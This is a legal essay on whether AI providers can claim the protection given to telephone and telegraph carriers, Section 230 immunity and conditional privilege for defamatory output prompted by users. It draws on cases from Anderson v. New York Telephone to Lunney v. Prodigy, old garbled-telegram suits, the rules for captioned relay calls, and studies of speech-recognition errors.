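# Common-carrier immunity and AI providers: who answers for content that users supply

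## Carriers, distributors and publishers: the legal background

A telephone company in the United States is not liable when a caller uses its line to defame someone, that is, to make a false statement that damages a person's reputation. This protection is often called common-carrier immunity, because telephone companies are legally classed as common carriers. A newspaper is liable for defamation that it prints, even when it is only quoting somebody. Companies that offer AI models also handle words that their customers supply, which raises the question of how much of the telephone company's protection they can claim.

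If a man telephones a shop and falsely says that its cashier steals from the till, the cashier can sue him, but the telephone company is not liable to her under the New York Court of Appeals' ruling in *Anderson v. New York Tel. Co.* (1974). If he instead asks a chatbot to write the shop a letter making the same accusation, the accusation is still his, and nobody at the company behind the chatbot has read it. But the company's software wrote the sentences, and it may have added a date, a sum of money and a witness that he never mentioned.

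### Four roles and what each answers for

In libel law, a publisher is anyone who communicates a statement to a third person, including a telephone caller. Anyone who repeats a libel is also a publisher, and is as liable as the person who said it first. In everyday speech, the word means only a business that chooses and edits what it prints. A newspaper is a publisher in both senses. The person suing must still prove fault, which means at least negligence, but a newspaper that picked the story and had time to check it will find it hard to plead ignorance.

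A distributor, such as a bookshop, newsstand or public library, passes on finished works that other people made. It is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the work was defamatory. "Reason to know" means having information that would lead a sensible person to that conclusion, such as a detailed letter from the victim. A bookseller has no duty to read its stock to check for defamatory material.

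A conduit, such as a home internet provider, passes on another person's message without choosing it, changing it or learning what it says. A plaintiff will therefore struggle to show that a conduit was at fault, and courts have generally not held conduits liable.

A common carrier must carry messages or goods for anyone who pays, on equal terms. Telegraph companies were common carriers, but their clerks read every message, so they could not plead ignorance of the contents. Judges instead gave them a conditional privilege, a defence that holds unless the company abuses it. An opinion in the intermediate appeal of *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co* took its version of this privilege from a 1966 draft of the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. Under that draft, the company may transmit a message it knows to be defamatory. It loses the defence only if the sender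 had no privilege to send the message and the transmitting employee knew or had reason to know this.

"Conduit" describes what a business does with a message, and "common carrier" describes what it owes its customers. A telephone company is both, but an email provider that turns away customers it dislikes can still be a conduit for the customers it accepts.

### Online services before and after Section 230

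The first computer networks for the public fitted none of these roles well. CompuServe sold subscribers access to thousands of information sources and more than 150 discussion forums. Its Journalism Forum, managed by an independent contractor, carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcasting. The owners of a competitor, Skuttlebut, sued CompuServe, alleging that Rumorville had called Skuttlebut a "start-up scam" in April 1990. In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc* (1991), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found that CompuServe had no chance to review an issue before it went online and took no share of the newsletter's fees. In a passage reproduced in the lawyer Martin Samson's summary of the case, the judge called the service an "electronic, for profit library" and held it to a distributor's standard. Skuttlebut's owners lost because they had no evidence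 that CompuServe knew or had reason to know about the statements.

Prodigy, a rival network with at least two million subscribers, marketed itself to families. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its "Money Talk" board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud. The firm sued for $200 million, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *Judge clears way for libel suit in cyberspace* (1995). Prodigy argued that nobody could manually review 60,000 messages a day. But it had content guidelines, software that screened posts for offensive language, and "Board Leaders" who could delete posts, and its own marketing director had compared it to a newspaper. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, held that Prodigy was a publisher. He reasoned that it had made a "conscious choice, to gain the benefits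 of editorial control" and had to accept the resulting liability.

The two rulings hardly conflict on the law, although EFF, the digital-rights group, says they do. Ain wrote that he fully agreed with *Cubby* and that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookshops or libraries. Both judges asked how much editorial control the company had, and they reached different answers. The resulting incentive alarmed Congress, because a network was safe if it removed nothing but liable for everything it missed if it tried to keep order. In the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Section 230*, Chris Cox, a sponsor of the law that followed, recalled the ruling as pushing companies towards an "anything goes" model. Ain had considered this objection and thought customers would pay enough extra for a supervised service to cover the risk.

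In February 1996, Congress enacted what is now known as Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under subsection (c)(1), no court may treat the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". Subsection (c)(2) separately protects good-faith decisions to remove material that the service considers objectionable. The exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property law.

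In 1997 a federal appeals court held that America Online could not be liable as a distributor for a user's posts, even after receiving a complaint, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc* recounts. Many federal courts have followed that ruling. An American online service therefore has more protection for other people's posts than a bookshop has for the books it sells, since even a detailed warning does not expose the service to a libel claim.

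Lawyers who want to extend or deny this protection to AI often appeal to the statute's purpose, but it had several. The conference report of January 1996, reprinted in *47 USC 230's Legislative History* on Eric Goldman's blog, names overruling *Stratton Oakmont* as one specific aim. The law's policy list adds the growth of the internet, a market free of regulation, and better filtering tools for parents. *What Was the Purpose of Section 230?* (2023), in the *Boston University Law Review*, finds different motives at different stages, from the House debate to the sponsors' later statements, and concludes that the purpose "is not static". Someone who stresses the freedom to moderate will see little reason to protect software that writes, while the aim of letting interactive services grow favors protecting it, but neither reading settles much without the statute's text.

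The most important words in the text are in subsection (f)(3), which defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. If the service itself is a content provider for a statement, the statement did not come from "another", and the service has no immunity for it. The phrase "in part" matters for chatbots because two parties can be content providers for the same sentence, such as the man who asked for the letter about the cashier and the company whose model wrote it. Courts decide whether the service's part is large enough by asking whether it contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful.

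### What an AI service does with a prompt

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. When a user types a request, the service usually puts other text in front of it, including standing instructions from the business that runs the chatbot, the earlier conversation and perhaps documents found by a search. The model then computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation hundreds or thousands of times until the answer ends. The same request can produce different wording each time. Filters may check the request or the answer, but ordinarily no employee sees either before the user receives the answer.

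Several businesses can be involved in answering a user's request to an AI model. The provider runs the model and has usually trained it. A host runs someone else's model on its own computers, and a router forwards each request to one of several models. The deployer builds the model into a product. The user gives the instruction. One company may fill several of these roles, and a firm that offers its own chatbot on its own website fills all of them except the user's.

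A company that deploys a chatbot can be liable for statements it did not write. *AI and Liability*, a June 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, describes the case of Air Canada, whose website chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline then refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but it lost and had to stand by the chatbot's statement as it would by any other on its website. However, the case concerned a company's promise to its own customer, and a libel on an outsider raises different questions.

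What the service does with the user's content matters as much as who runs it, and three operations need separate names.

- Relay passes content on unchanged. A messaging app that delivers a text exactly as the sender typed it is relaying, and so is a router that hands a prompt to a model.
- Conversion changes the form and is meant to keep the content. A tenant pastes in a letter from the landlord and asks for it in Spanish.
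- Generation produces new content from an instruction. The letter about the cashier is an example, and so is a birthday poem.

The same model can do all three within a minute, so nobody can tell from the company's name or type of business which operation took place. The boundaries between them are also unclear. A mistranslation can accuse somebody of something the original did not, and a summary may change the meaning of its source by leaving things out. The Schneier on Security essay treats AI summaries of web pages as publishing, because the software rewrites other people's words instead of quoting them.

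Section 230 gives some guidance on services that convert content. Its definition of an interactive computer service includes providers of "access software", and subsection (f)(4) lists what such software may do, including filter, digest, forward, reorganize or translate content. Congress evidently thought a service could translate content and still fall within the statute. The list does not include composing new content. It also settles only who is eligible for protection, and a company whose software performs these functions can still be a content provider for a particular sentence.

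Nolan (2025), in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, reported in October 2025 that no court had yet ruled on whether the statute covers AI output. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma told Nolan that immunity often still applies when AI extracts quotations or snippets, as a search engine does, but that a chatbot's answer looks "far more like authored speech". The companies' best reply relies on older cases about ranking and recommendation. Courts have held that a platform does not become the author of users' material by sorting it with an algorithm that applies neutral rules, and on this view a model also only processes what the user typed. But a ranking algorithm does not change the posts it sorts, which weakens the analogy. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer who explained the companies' argument to Nolan, did not think the text of the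 statute supported it.

### A duty to serve and freedom from liability

The phrase "common-carrier immunity" combines a duty to serve everyone with freedom from liability for content. The law can and does separate the two. Since 1996, social media companies have had a good deal of this freedom with no duty to carry anyone's posts.

Even a common carrier's duty is not clearly defined. *Uncommon Carriage* (Reid, 2024) reviews the American record since the Civil War and finds no coherent body of common-carriage law. It separates three questions that people often treat as one: which businesses are common carriers, what rules bind them, and how far the First Amendment, which protects speech from government control, permits those rules. Liability for content comes up as a detail within the second question.

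Congress has mostly defined common carriers by listing them and then changing the list. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 covered railways and some shipping. Congress added oil pipelines in 1906 and telegraph and telephone companies in 1910, and it expressly excluded radio broadcasters in 1934. Since 1996 the law has distinguished telecommunications services from information services, and the Federal Communications Commission, the agency in charge, may not treat information services as common carriers. The Commission has moved internet access providers back and forth between the two categories as administrations changed.

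In Reid's account, judges also failed to find a feature that defines a common carrier. One popular test is whether a firm "holds itself out" as serving the whole public, but a firm that starts refusing customers no longer meets that test, so it would escape the duty to serve by breaching it. Market power fails as a test too, because many dominant firms, including eyeglass sellers and candymakers, have never been carriers.

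The rules for common carriers also varied. New York's telegraph statute of 1848 required companies to send dispatches in the order received, but let them arrange to send newspapers' dispatches out of turn. Telephone companies could cut off lines used for illegal gambling, and were sometimes required to. Courts split on defamatory messages. In 1940 a federal appeals court held in *O'Brien v. Western Union* that a telegraph company's duty to carry messages implicitly extended to defamatory ones. Other courts held telegraph and telephone companies liable for knowingly transmitting defamatory or otherwise illegal messages, so common-carrier status did not guarantee immunity.

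Some scholars nonetheless see a bargain in the history, with protection as the reward for equal service. Adam Candeub, a law professor whose work Texas and Florida cited in defence of their social media laws, has described Section 230 as such a deal, except that the government asked for nothing in return. Reid thinks this exception defeats the idea, because platforms have had the immunity for more than twenty-five years without a licence or any duty to carry. (The statute does impose one small obligation, added in 1998, to tell new customers that parental-control tools exist.) He adds that removing the immunity would not create a duty to carry, and that Congress would have to write one.

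AI companies are far from serving everyone equally. They close accounts, publish lists of forbidden uses and train their models to decline requests, and most people would think worse of them if they stopped. A provider that asks for the telephone company's protection is therefore asking for it without having the duty to serve, which was one reason the telephone company was cleared in 1974.

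## Anderson v. New York Telephone: why the telephone company was not liable

In 1969 Leroy Anderson was a bishop in the Church of God in Christ and supervised 65 of its congregations in western New York. Donald Jackson, the local sponsor of an organization called Let Freedom Ring, urged listeners of his weekly Buffalo radio program to dial either of two telephone numbers. Callers heard a recording played through a connecting unit that Jackson leased from the New York Telephone Company. On January 14 he put up a message claiming that the bishop had fathered several children by girls and left the welfare authorities to make up the cost of supporting them. Jackson also phoned Anderson and told him to call the number.

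According to the New York Appellate Division (1973), Anderson went the same day to the county's social services department, which gave him a letter saying that it had no record of him as a putative father. The next day he and six of his ministers took the letter to the telephone company's Buffalo manager, who dialed the number, listened, and said that the company would contact Jackson and see about having the recording discontinued. The recording kept playing, and by the end of February Jackson had put up four more, one about a pastor who had a baby by his own daughter. Another company supervisor refused to dial the number or cut off the service. Asked at trial whether anyone had offered him proof that the recordings were true, he replied, "No, nor did I ask for any." That May, 26 of the 65 churches voted to leave Anderson's jurisdiction.

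Anderson had also gone to the police, who said they had no authority to restrain Jackson, and his lawyer advised him that New York law did not allow an injunction. He sued the telephone company for libel. After hearing all the evidence, the trial judge dismissed the case without sending it to the jury, ruling that the company had not published the recordings.

### The majority's duty to investigate

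The Appellate Division ordered a new trial by three votes to two. The majority accepted that a telegraph company has to send messages quickly and has no time to check them. But Jackson's recordings ran for weeks, and the telephone company knew what was in them. The majority thought a jury could find the company liable for passing them on with reckless disregard of whether they were true.

The majority had in mind a small inquiry in which the company would contact the sender and ask what evidence he had. If it found even slight evidence of truth, it should leave the service alone and need not fear a libel claim. If it cut him off, he could win damages only by proving that the message was true or that he had not been reckless about its truth, and the company could still avoid liability by showing that it had not been reckless either. The majority did not consider this a great burden for a utility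 with revenues in the billions. It also pointed out that the company could have removed the connecting unit and left Jackson's ordinary telephone lines working.

Justice Witmer, dissenting, thought the inquiry would have achieved nothing. Jackson would have vouched for his story, as he did at trial. Two of Anderson's own ministers testified that they had believed the recordings, and Anderson conceded that many details were accurate, apart from the sexual and other scandalous accusations. Under the majority's own rule, that was enough for the company to keep carrying the recordings. The majority sent the case to a jury anyway, so no lawyer could have told the company what kind of inquiry would protect it, and a cautious company would end up checking stories as a newspaper does.

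He also gave the example of party workers who telephone voters and read a script criticizing an official, who then complains that parts of it are untrue. Under the majority's rule the company would have to monitor the calls, decide who was right, and perhaps cut off the party in the middle of a campaign. If it decided wrongly, damages would come too late to help the candidate.

### No publication

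In October 1974 the New York Court of Appeals reversed the Appellate Division. All six participating judges voted for the company, and the court adopted Witmer's dissent instead of writing a new lead opinion. Witmer had made two arguments, either of which was enough for the company to win.

Witmer first argued that the company had not published anything. When a customer sends a telegram, the telegraph company's employees themselves pass on the libel, because one clerk communicates it to a second, who communicates it to the addressee. In *Paton v. Great Northwestern Telegraph Co. of Canada*, a Minnesota case of 1919, the company had published a message both to the operators who handled it and to the plaintiff's husband, who received it. In a telephone call, the caller speaks directly to the listener and no employee repeats a word. Witmer thought it made no difference that Jackson used a machine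 to speak for him. He compared the company to a firm that leases a loudspeaker to somebody who then makes a defamatory speech. Such a firm is not liable even if it knows what the customer is saying, because it has not "participated in preparing the message, exercised any discretion or control over its communication" or assumed responsibility for it.

Judge Gabrielli, joined by one colleague, would have decided the case solely on the ground that the telephone company had not published the libel. A publisher, he wrote, must have had "a direct hand in disseminating the material". He reasoned that IBM would not be liable for a libel typed on one of its leased typewriters, or Xerox for one copied on its machines, even if they had notice. The telephone company had even less control over how its equipment was used, because as a public utility it had to supply that equipment for any legal use.

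One objection to the comparison is that the telephone company could have stopped the recordings by removing a piece of equipment, whereas IBM cannot stop someone from typing. Whether the company was allowed to do so depended on its tariff, the published terms on which regulators let it operate. The tariff permitted it to end service without notice for "prohibited, unlawful or improper use". The Appellate Division majority thought that this covered the recordings. Witmer took "improper" to mean criminal uses, including fraud on the company, and Gabrielli agreed that the tariff gave no power to cut off a subscriber for defamation. So the company's lack of control was partly a matter of law, and a business that writes its own terms of service cannot make that argument in the same way.

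Gabrielli also distinguished the telephone company from the media (newspapers, broadcasters and telegraph companies), which put out information "after processing it in one way or another". A provider that runs a customer's words through a language model processes them, so it would need another argument to show that it was as passive as a telephone line.

### The conditional privilege

Witmer also reasoned that even if the company had published the recordings, it had the conditional privilege in section 612(2) of the Restatement draft. As a utility with a duty to transmit messages, it would lose that privilege only if Jackson had no privilege to send the messages and the company's employees knew or had reason to know this.

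The utility's protection therefore depends on the sender's right to speak. Witmer regarded Anderson as a public figure, so under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) Jackson was protected unless he knew that his accusations were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. To defeat the company's privilege, Anderson had to show that the company had reason to know that Jackson was lying or reckless about the truth. The letter from social services was some evidence that the accusations were false, but not of what Jackson believed. The communications lawyer Fried (1999), in *Dodging the Communications Decency Act when Analyzing Libel Liability of On-line Services*, noted that the final Restatement later expressly protected a utility even when it knows the statement is false.

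The Appellate Division majority found this "derivative" privilege perverse. If a sender honestly believed his message when he recorded it and then died, became incompetent or disappeared, his privilege and the company's might survive long after everyone knew the recording was false. Witmer replied that a telephone contract ends when the subscriber dies or becomes incompetent, but he had no specific answer for a sender who disappeared.

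When the sender has no privilege, the carrier's position is much weaker. In *Paton*, the sender had no reason to believe the telegram and did not act in good faith, so his message was not privileged. The Fourth Circuit's *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. Lesesne* (1950) concerned a telegram that blamed a named official for a death, and the company relied on an older wording of section 612. Under that wording, it could transmit even an "obviously defamatory" message but still lost the privilege through what its agents knew or had reason to know.

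Under a second version of New York's test, which a court applied in *Klein v. Western Union* (1939), the victim must prove that the carrier acted with actual malice or bad faith. The court explained that a telegraph company is in a "precarious position" because the sender can sue if it refuses or delays a message and the victim can sue if it sends one. Witmer found no bad faith in Anderson's case because the company had left the recordings alone on its lawyers' advice that it had no right to interfere.

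### Ten reasons and four facts

Witmer listed ten reasons for the privilege, and half of them concern the subscriber. People have a right to keep their telephone service, to use public facilities for speech, and to talk without excessive monitoring. They should not lose a line for speech the First Amendment protects, and they deserve a hearing before anyone cuts them off. Four more reasons concern the company. It has no editorial responsibility for private messages, it could face suits from both sides, it would find investigating complaints very expensive, and it shows no malice by declining to censor one customer when it serves nearly everybody. The remaining reason is that the victim can answer the accusation in public and sue the sender.

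Taken together, the opinions rest on four facts about the telephone company, against which other services can be checked.

- It did not help prepare the message. Jackson composed and recorded every word.
- It did not control the message's communication. Callers dialed, the machine answered, and no employee chose what they heard.
- It had a duty to serve. The Louisiana Legislature's *Duty to transmit messages* shows what such a duty looks like in statute: telegraph and telephone companies must transmit all communications "not contrary to law or public policy" for anyone who offers the usual rates.
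- It could not reasonably monitor calls. Listening in would have invaded its subscribers' privacy, and judging the truth of what they said would have taken the resources of a newspaper.

The facts about preparation and control support the finding that the company published nothing. Gabrielli thought IBM would not be liable for what people typed on its leased typewriters, even though it had no duty to lease them to anyone. The duty to serve and the difficulty of monitoring matter at the second step, as reasons to grant a privilege to a carrier that did publish. A company whose model writes the letter accusing the cashier has helped prepare the message, so it would need the privilege, but it has no duty to serve that would help justify one.

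The difficulty of monitoring was also the weakest of the four facts in *Anderson*, because anyone could dial in and hear the recordings, unlike a private conversation. Two of the company's employees had done so. The company won although it knew what the recordings contained.

This protection is much narrower than blanket immunity. A company that takes part in a message can be its publisher, and a carrier that acts in bad faith loses the privilege. Section 230's rule about other people's content has no exception for bad faith. *Anderson* also applied New York libel law, and other states were free to treat their telephone companies differently.

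### Can the carrier make the speaker give a name?

The victim's right to sue the sender is of little use if the victim cannot identify the sender. Jackson did not hide his identity, but in the 1960s the Federal Communications Commission received complaints about anonymous recorded messages, many of them abusive or libelous. To avoid federal legislation, the Bell telephone companies drafted tariffs requiring each recording to give the name and address of whoever was responsible for it. Regulators in 46 states approved such rules. The California Public Utilities Commission (1967) considered an examiner's proposal to let the local company require the name, but require the address only if the directory did not list it.

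Fred Huntley, whose California recordings also went out under the slogan "Let Freedom Ring", refused to name himself and challenged the rule together with the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California. The state's supreme court annulled it. Peters (1968), in *Huntley v. Public Util. Com*, relied on a 1960 ruling in which the U.S. Supreme Court had struck down a ban on anonymous handbills. People with unpopular opinions may stay silent if they have to sign them. The rule affected only about 5 percent of subscribers with answering devices, but he stressed that freedom of speech exists mainly to protect minorities. The company could address each of its worries with a narrower measure. If it feared that callers would take the message for its own, it could require a disclaimer. Anyone libeled by a recording could get the speaker's name from the company's records, which had been open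 to inquirers since October 1965. A New York court rejected a similar rule in 1969, in *Figari v. New York Telephone*.

These rulings depended on the tariff being an act of the state, since it had force only because a public agency approved it. Peters contrasted the company with a newspaper, which may dissociate itself from an advertisement in any way it likes. An AI provider has similar freedom and can require its customers to identify themselves or label what they publish, but a law compelling every speaker to do so would have to overcome the objection in *Huntley*.

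### E-mail and bulletin boards: Lunney v. Prodigy

In September 1994, someone opened several Prodigy accounts in the name of Alexander Lunney, a 15-year-old Boy Scout. The impostor e-mailed an obscene threat to a local scoutmaster and posted two vulgar messages on a bulletin board. The police and the scout leaders believed Lunney's denials, and Prodigy closed the accounts and apologized. Nobody identified the impostor. Lunney's father sued Prodigy on his son's behalf for libel and negligence.

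The Appellate Division ruled for Prodigy in *Lunney v. Prodigy Services Company*, where Bracken (1998) applied *Anderson* and rejected the reasoning of *Stratton Oakmont*. Prodigy had software that removed certain epithets. Bracken did not count this as editorial control, because an offensive message can be written in impeccable prose and a swear word can be affectionate. Editorial control takes judgment, he wrote, and "no computer program has such a capacity". That premise no longer holds, because a language model can recognize a politely worded threat. But Bracken also relied on the fact that no employee had approved the messages, and ordinarily no employee approves a chatbot's answers either. A court applying his reasoning today would have to decide whether control requires a decision by a person or whether any informed decision to let a message through is enough.

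The state's highest court affirmed the result in December 1999. In *Lunney v. Prodigy Servs. Co*, Rosenblatt (1999) described e-mail as a hybrid of the telephone call and the letter. He reasoned that Prodigy was "merely a conduit" for its subscribers' e-mail, like a telephone company, which nobody expects to supervise its subscribers' conversations. He also gave Prodigy the conditional privilege, because the public would not be well served if a company had to screen millions of e-mails to avoid liability.

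Rosenblatt was more careful about bulletin boards. Their operators generally know more about what is on them, and while some boards post messages instantly, others hold them long enough for someone to edit or refuse them. He held that Prodigy was not the publisher of the two posts and left open whether another operator might be. Lunney argued that Prodigy had reserved the right in its membership agreement to screen posts. Rosenblatt answered that removing vulgarities from some messages would not make Prodigy responsible for the millions of others it had left alone. An AI provider that blocks some requests could use the same argument about messages it merely carries, but the argument is little help with an answer that the provider's own model composed.

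Prodigy also invoked Section 230, which Congress had passed after the events, but the court found no need to decide whether it applied. The court also declined to make Prodigy verify the identity of every new subscriber, because it thought this would open the company to limitless liability.

### Does the comparison work without a duty to serve?

Fried, who worked in the common-carrier bureau of the Federal Communications Commission but wrote in his own name, had published his objections three days before the final ruling. He argued that both steps of *Anderson* depend on the defendant being a common carrier, which cannot refuse reasonable requests for service. Prodigy could refuse anyone, and online services were already restricting spam. The Commission had repeatedly held that internet services were not common carriers, and Prodigy itself had denied being one.

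Fried was wrong about publication, because a business can avoid being a publisher without having a duty to serve everyone. Witmer's example of a business that publishes nothing was the owner of a loudspeaker, who has no duty to lease it to anybody. Fried also argued that a service's power to restrict its users made it more than a telephone company, but Prodigy did not use that power here, so the power does not show that Prodigy took part in these messages.

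His objection to the privilege is much stronger. Section 612 covers a utility "under a duty to transmit", and a utility is in the precarious position described in *Klein* because a sender can sue it for refusing. Rosenblatt relied on the burden of screening instead of that duty. That burden is a good reason not to make a service search for libels, but it has little bearing on a libel that the victim has already pointed out. Fried also caught Bracken misstating the test. Bracken had asked whether Prodigy knew that the message was false, but the Restatement test depends on what the carrier knew about the sender's privilege.

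Fried would have treated Prodigy as a distributor, liable only if it knew or should have known of the defamatory content. Lunney would probably have lost on that test too, since Prodigy had not examined the messages. The two approaches lead to different results once a complaint arrives. If Anderson had taken his letter from social services to a business that was free to drop Jackson as a customer, that business could not have argued that the law required it to keep playing the recordings.

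## Telegrams, captioned calls and language models: relays that can change the words

Every caller who dialed Donald Jackson's number heard exactly what he had recorded. A telegram could arrive with different words, because one operator converted the text into Morse code and another converted it back, and on long routes a relay station did both again. Captioning software and language models also convert words from one form to another. The old cases about garbled telegrams are therefore a closer match than the telephone cases for deciding who is liable when the words come out wrong.

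### One letter in a wool order

On June 16, 1887, Frank Primrose, a wool dealer in Philadelphia, telegraphed his buyer William Toland in Kansas that he had bought 500,000 pounds of wool. They used a private code in which "bay" meant "I have bought" and "buy" had its ordinary meaning. Somewhere between the relay station at Brookville and the office at Ellis, "bay" became "buy", and Toland read the message as an order to buy 500,000 pounds. One extra dot was enough to change the word, because in telegraph code "a" is a dot and a dash and "u" is two dots and a dash. Toland, whose earlier instructions were to buy 50,000 pounds and wait, bought about 300,000, and Primrose lost more than $20,000 in settling with the sellers.

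Primrose had paid $1.15, the ordinary price, and bought neither of the extra protections offered on the back of the form. At the ordinary price, Western Union would owe no more than a refund for a mistake, even a negligent one. For an extra half of that price, the receiving office would telegraph the message back for comparison, and the company would owe up to fifty times the ordinary price. Customers could also buy insurance, which cost 2 percent of the agreed risk for distances over 1,000 miles, or $400 on a loss of $20,000.

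In *Primrose v. Western Union Tel. Co.* (1894), the U.S. Supreme Court held the sender to the telegraph company's terms, with two justices dissenting. Justice Gray's opinion first explained why the company did not face the strict rule for carriers of goods, who were liable for almost any loss, whether or not they were careless. A railway has the goods in its hands, could steal them, and can ask what they are worth. Telegraph companies had to serve all customers alike, but Gray wrote that "they are not common carriers" (Congress gave them that status in 1910). They received only a message, which had to be "translated and transmitted through different symbols" and was therefore prone to mistakes. Changing the form of a message makes a business look less like a conduit in a libel case, but in *Primrose* it was a reason for the company to owe less.

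Western Union could not escape all liability for negligence, but it could limit the amount if the limit was reasonable. Gray quoted state rulings that no such term would protect a company from its own gross negligence or willful misconduct. The Illinois Supreme Court had refused to enforce the same term after a broker received an order to sell 1,000 shares instead of 100. It reasoned that a customer who paid the ordinary price had already paid for correct transmission. Gray answered that the ordinary price bought only transmission at the customer's own risk.

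Gray's answer was generous to the company, because the form also excluded errors in coded messages "in any case". Even if Primrose had paid for the comparison and it had missed the mistake, he might have recovered nothing. Gray also had a second ground that did not depend on the printed terms. Under the English case *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), someone who breaks a contract owes only the losses that both sides could have foreseen, and Western Union's operators could not understand the message. A year later, in *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Coggin*, the Eighth Circuit described the rule on unrepeated messages as settled law in the federal courts.

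An AI provider whose terms warn of mistakes and cap its liability is doing much the same as Western Union. Its customers can also check the work for free, since the original and the new version are both on the screen. But people who ask for a translation, such as a tenant who wants the landlord's letter in Spanish, often cannot compare the two because they cannot read one of the languages. Gray's second ground fits AI services less well, because most users write in plain language and many explain why the task matters. A court would have to decide whether information that only software has received counts as notice to the company.

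The cap also binds only those who agreed to it. Gray set aside several rulings against telegraph companies because the plaintiffs were recipients who had not accepted the terms before the message arrived. Someone the message defames has even less connection to the contract.

### Errors that created a libel

In September 1900 the Baton Rouge correspondent of the New Orleans *Times-Democrat* reported by telegram that the Rev. Thomas Upton, "a cultured gentleman", had presented a petition for a vote on banning liquor sales. The telegram arrived with "colored" in place of "cultured". The newspaper's editors, following house style, changed "colored gentleman" to "negro" and printed it. Louisiana's courts at the time treated a false report that a white man was black as libel. Upton sued the newspaper for $5,000.

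Upton won $50 from a newspaper in the Supreme Court of Louisiana's *Upton v. Times-Democrat Publishing Co* (1900). Justice Breaux found no malice, a prompt apology and very little real injury, but a newspaper was then liable even for a harmful untruth that reached its columns "by the merest accident". Modern American law instead requires proof of fault. Breaux also thought that the editors' change of wording gave Upton no separate complaint, because the false statement was already in the telegram they received, in equally objectionable words.

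The *Times-Democrat* tried to bring the Postal Telegraph Company into the case to cover its loss. The trial judge dismissed the telegraph company, ruling that nobody can claim that kind of indemnity for a libel, and the newspaper did not appeal.

The other case involved missing words. In August 1892 a stringer in Cincinnati wired the New York *World* that Evan Smith, who worked for his millionaire brother-in-law Alexander McDonald, had vanished six months earlier and was living in luxury near Windsor, Canada. It added that McDonald vouched for Smith's accounts. The *World* printed that McDonald himself had vanished and was living in luxury in Canada, then a well-known refuge for embezzlers. McDonald sued, and a jury awarded him $5,000.

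In *Press Pub. Co. v. McDonald* (1894), a libel case, the *World* had only some evidence that the mistake in its dispatch happened during telegraph transmission. The telegraph company's employees had taken down the dispatches in the newspaper's own office, but nobody could find the written copy. The Second Circuit ordered a new trial because McDonald's lawyer had read another judge's opinion aloud to the jury. But Judge Lacombe, citing *Primrose*, thought the jury was entitled to punish the newspaper. The *World* knew that errors "occur quite frequently" in dispatches from distant cities, and it could have had the dispatches repeated. To save time or money, its system made no provision for that, even when a dispatch attacked a private person's character.

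That reasoning also fits anyone who publishes machine-made transcripts or summaries. A business is in roughly the *World*'s position if it knows its software makes mistakes, could check the output with little time or money, and publishes accusations without checking. The argument is weaker when checking takes a lot of either, although Lacombe was not swayed by evidence that repeating every dispatch would have made the paper miss its deadline.

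Neither ruling decided what a telegraph company would owe to someone defamed by the company's own mistake. The conditional privilege in *Anderson* depended on the sender's right to send the message, so it makes little sense for an accusation that the sender never made. A clerk who drops the words that clear a man has also helped to prepare the message, which the telephone company in *Anderson* had not done. The telegraph company's better defense would be that an ordinary slip is not a serious enough fault to make it liable.

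### Captioned calls and the ban on altering them

American telephone companies must provide relay services for people who cannot hear or speak well enough to use an ordinary telephone. In the original form, a deaf person types on a text device, and an operator reads the words aloud to the other party and types the reply. A captioned telephone lets a person with some hearing listen to the other party while reading their words on a screen. In the fully automatic version, speech recognition software writes the captions without an operator.

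These duties come from the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. The U.S. Code section *Telecommunications services for hearing-impaired and speech-impaired individuals* covers carriers of both interstate and local calls. *Implementing the Telecommunications Provisions*, an early account of the law, explains that the Federal Communications Commission had to set minimum standards that would make relay functionally equivalent to ordinary telephone service, available at any hour and with no restrictions on content. A history from Gallaudet University Press calls the relay operators "the human equivalents of the dial tone".

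Three of the statute's rules, in the text reproduced by FindLaw, bear on liability. Relay operators may not refuse calls or limit their length, because that would breach the obligations of common carriers. They may not disclose what they hear or keep records of it after the call ends. The third rule bars them from "intentionally altering a relayed conversation". The Commission's rules also require operators to relay everything verbatim unless the user asks for a summary or for interpretation of sign language.

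The word "intentionally" leaves honest mistakes outside the ban. Suppose a shopkeeper who is hard of hearing takes a call from a supplier, who says the cashier never took money from the till. If the caption drops "never", the shopkeeper reads an accusation that nobody made. An operator who misheard would not have broken the rule, and it is hard to see how software that misheard could have. The ban makes more sense applied to the people who configure the software. A company that set its captions to mask swear words or tidy up a caller's grammar would be altering conversations on purpose.

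The three rules do not settle whether the cashier could sue, and she would have trouble proving her case. In *Primrose*, operators at Brookville and Ellis had kept copies, so the Court could tell that the mistake happened between the two offices. Western Union's customers could also ask for their messages back. A relay operator, however, must not keep any record of what was said. The supplier never saw the caption and the shopkeeper never heard the word, so nobody can compare the two unless one of them recorded the call or saved the text.

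Captioning still has the best claim to the telephone company's protection of any service in which AI rewrites a user's words. Captioning providers have a duty to serve, they do not choose what people say, and the law limits what they may keep. They differ from the telephone company in *Anderson* only in that they help prepare the message. A general chatbot that translates the same conversation has much less in common with that company, because it may refuse the job, store the text and offer a summary that nobody requested.

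### How often software changes what it hears

Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, has drawn the most scrutiny. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke and colleagues, 2024) tested it on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were nowhere in the audio. Of these invented passages, 38 percent were harmful because they described violence, made up associations or implied a false authority.

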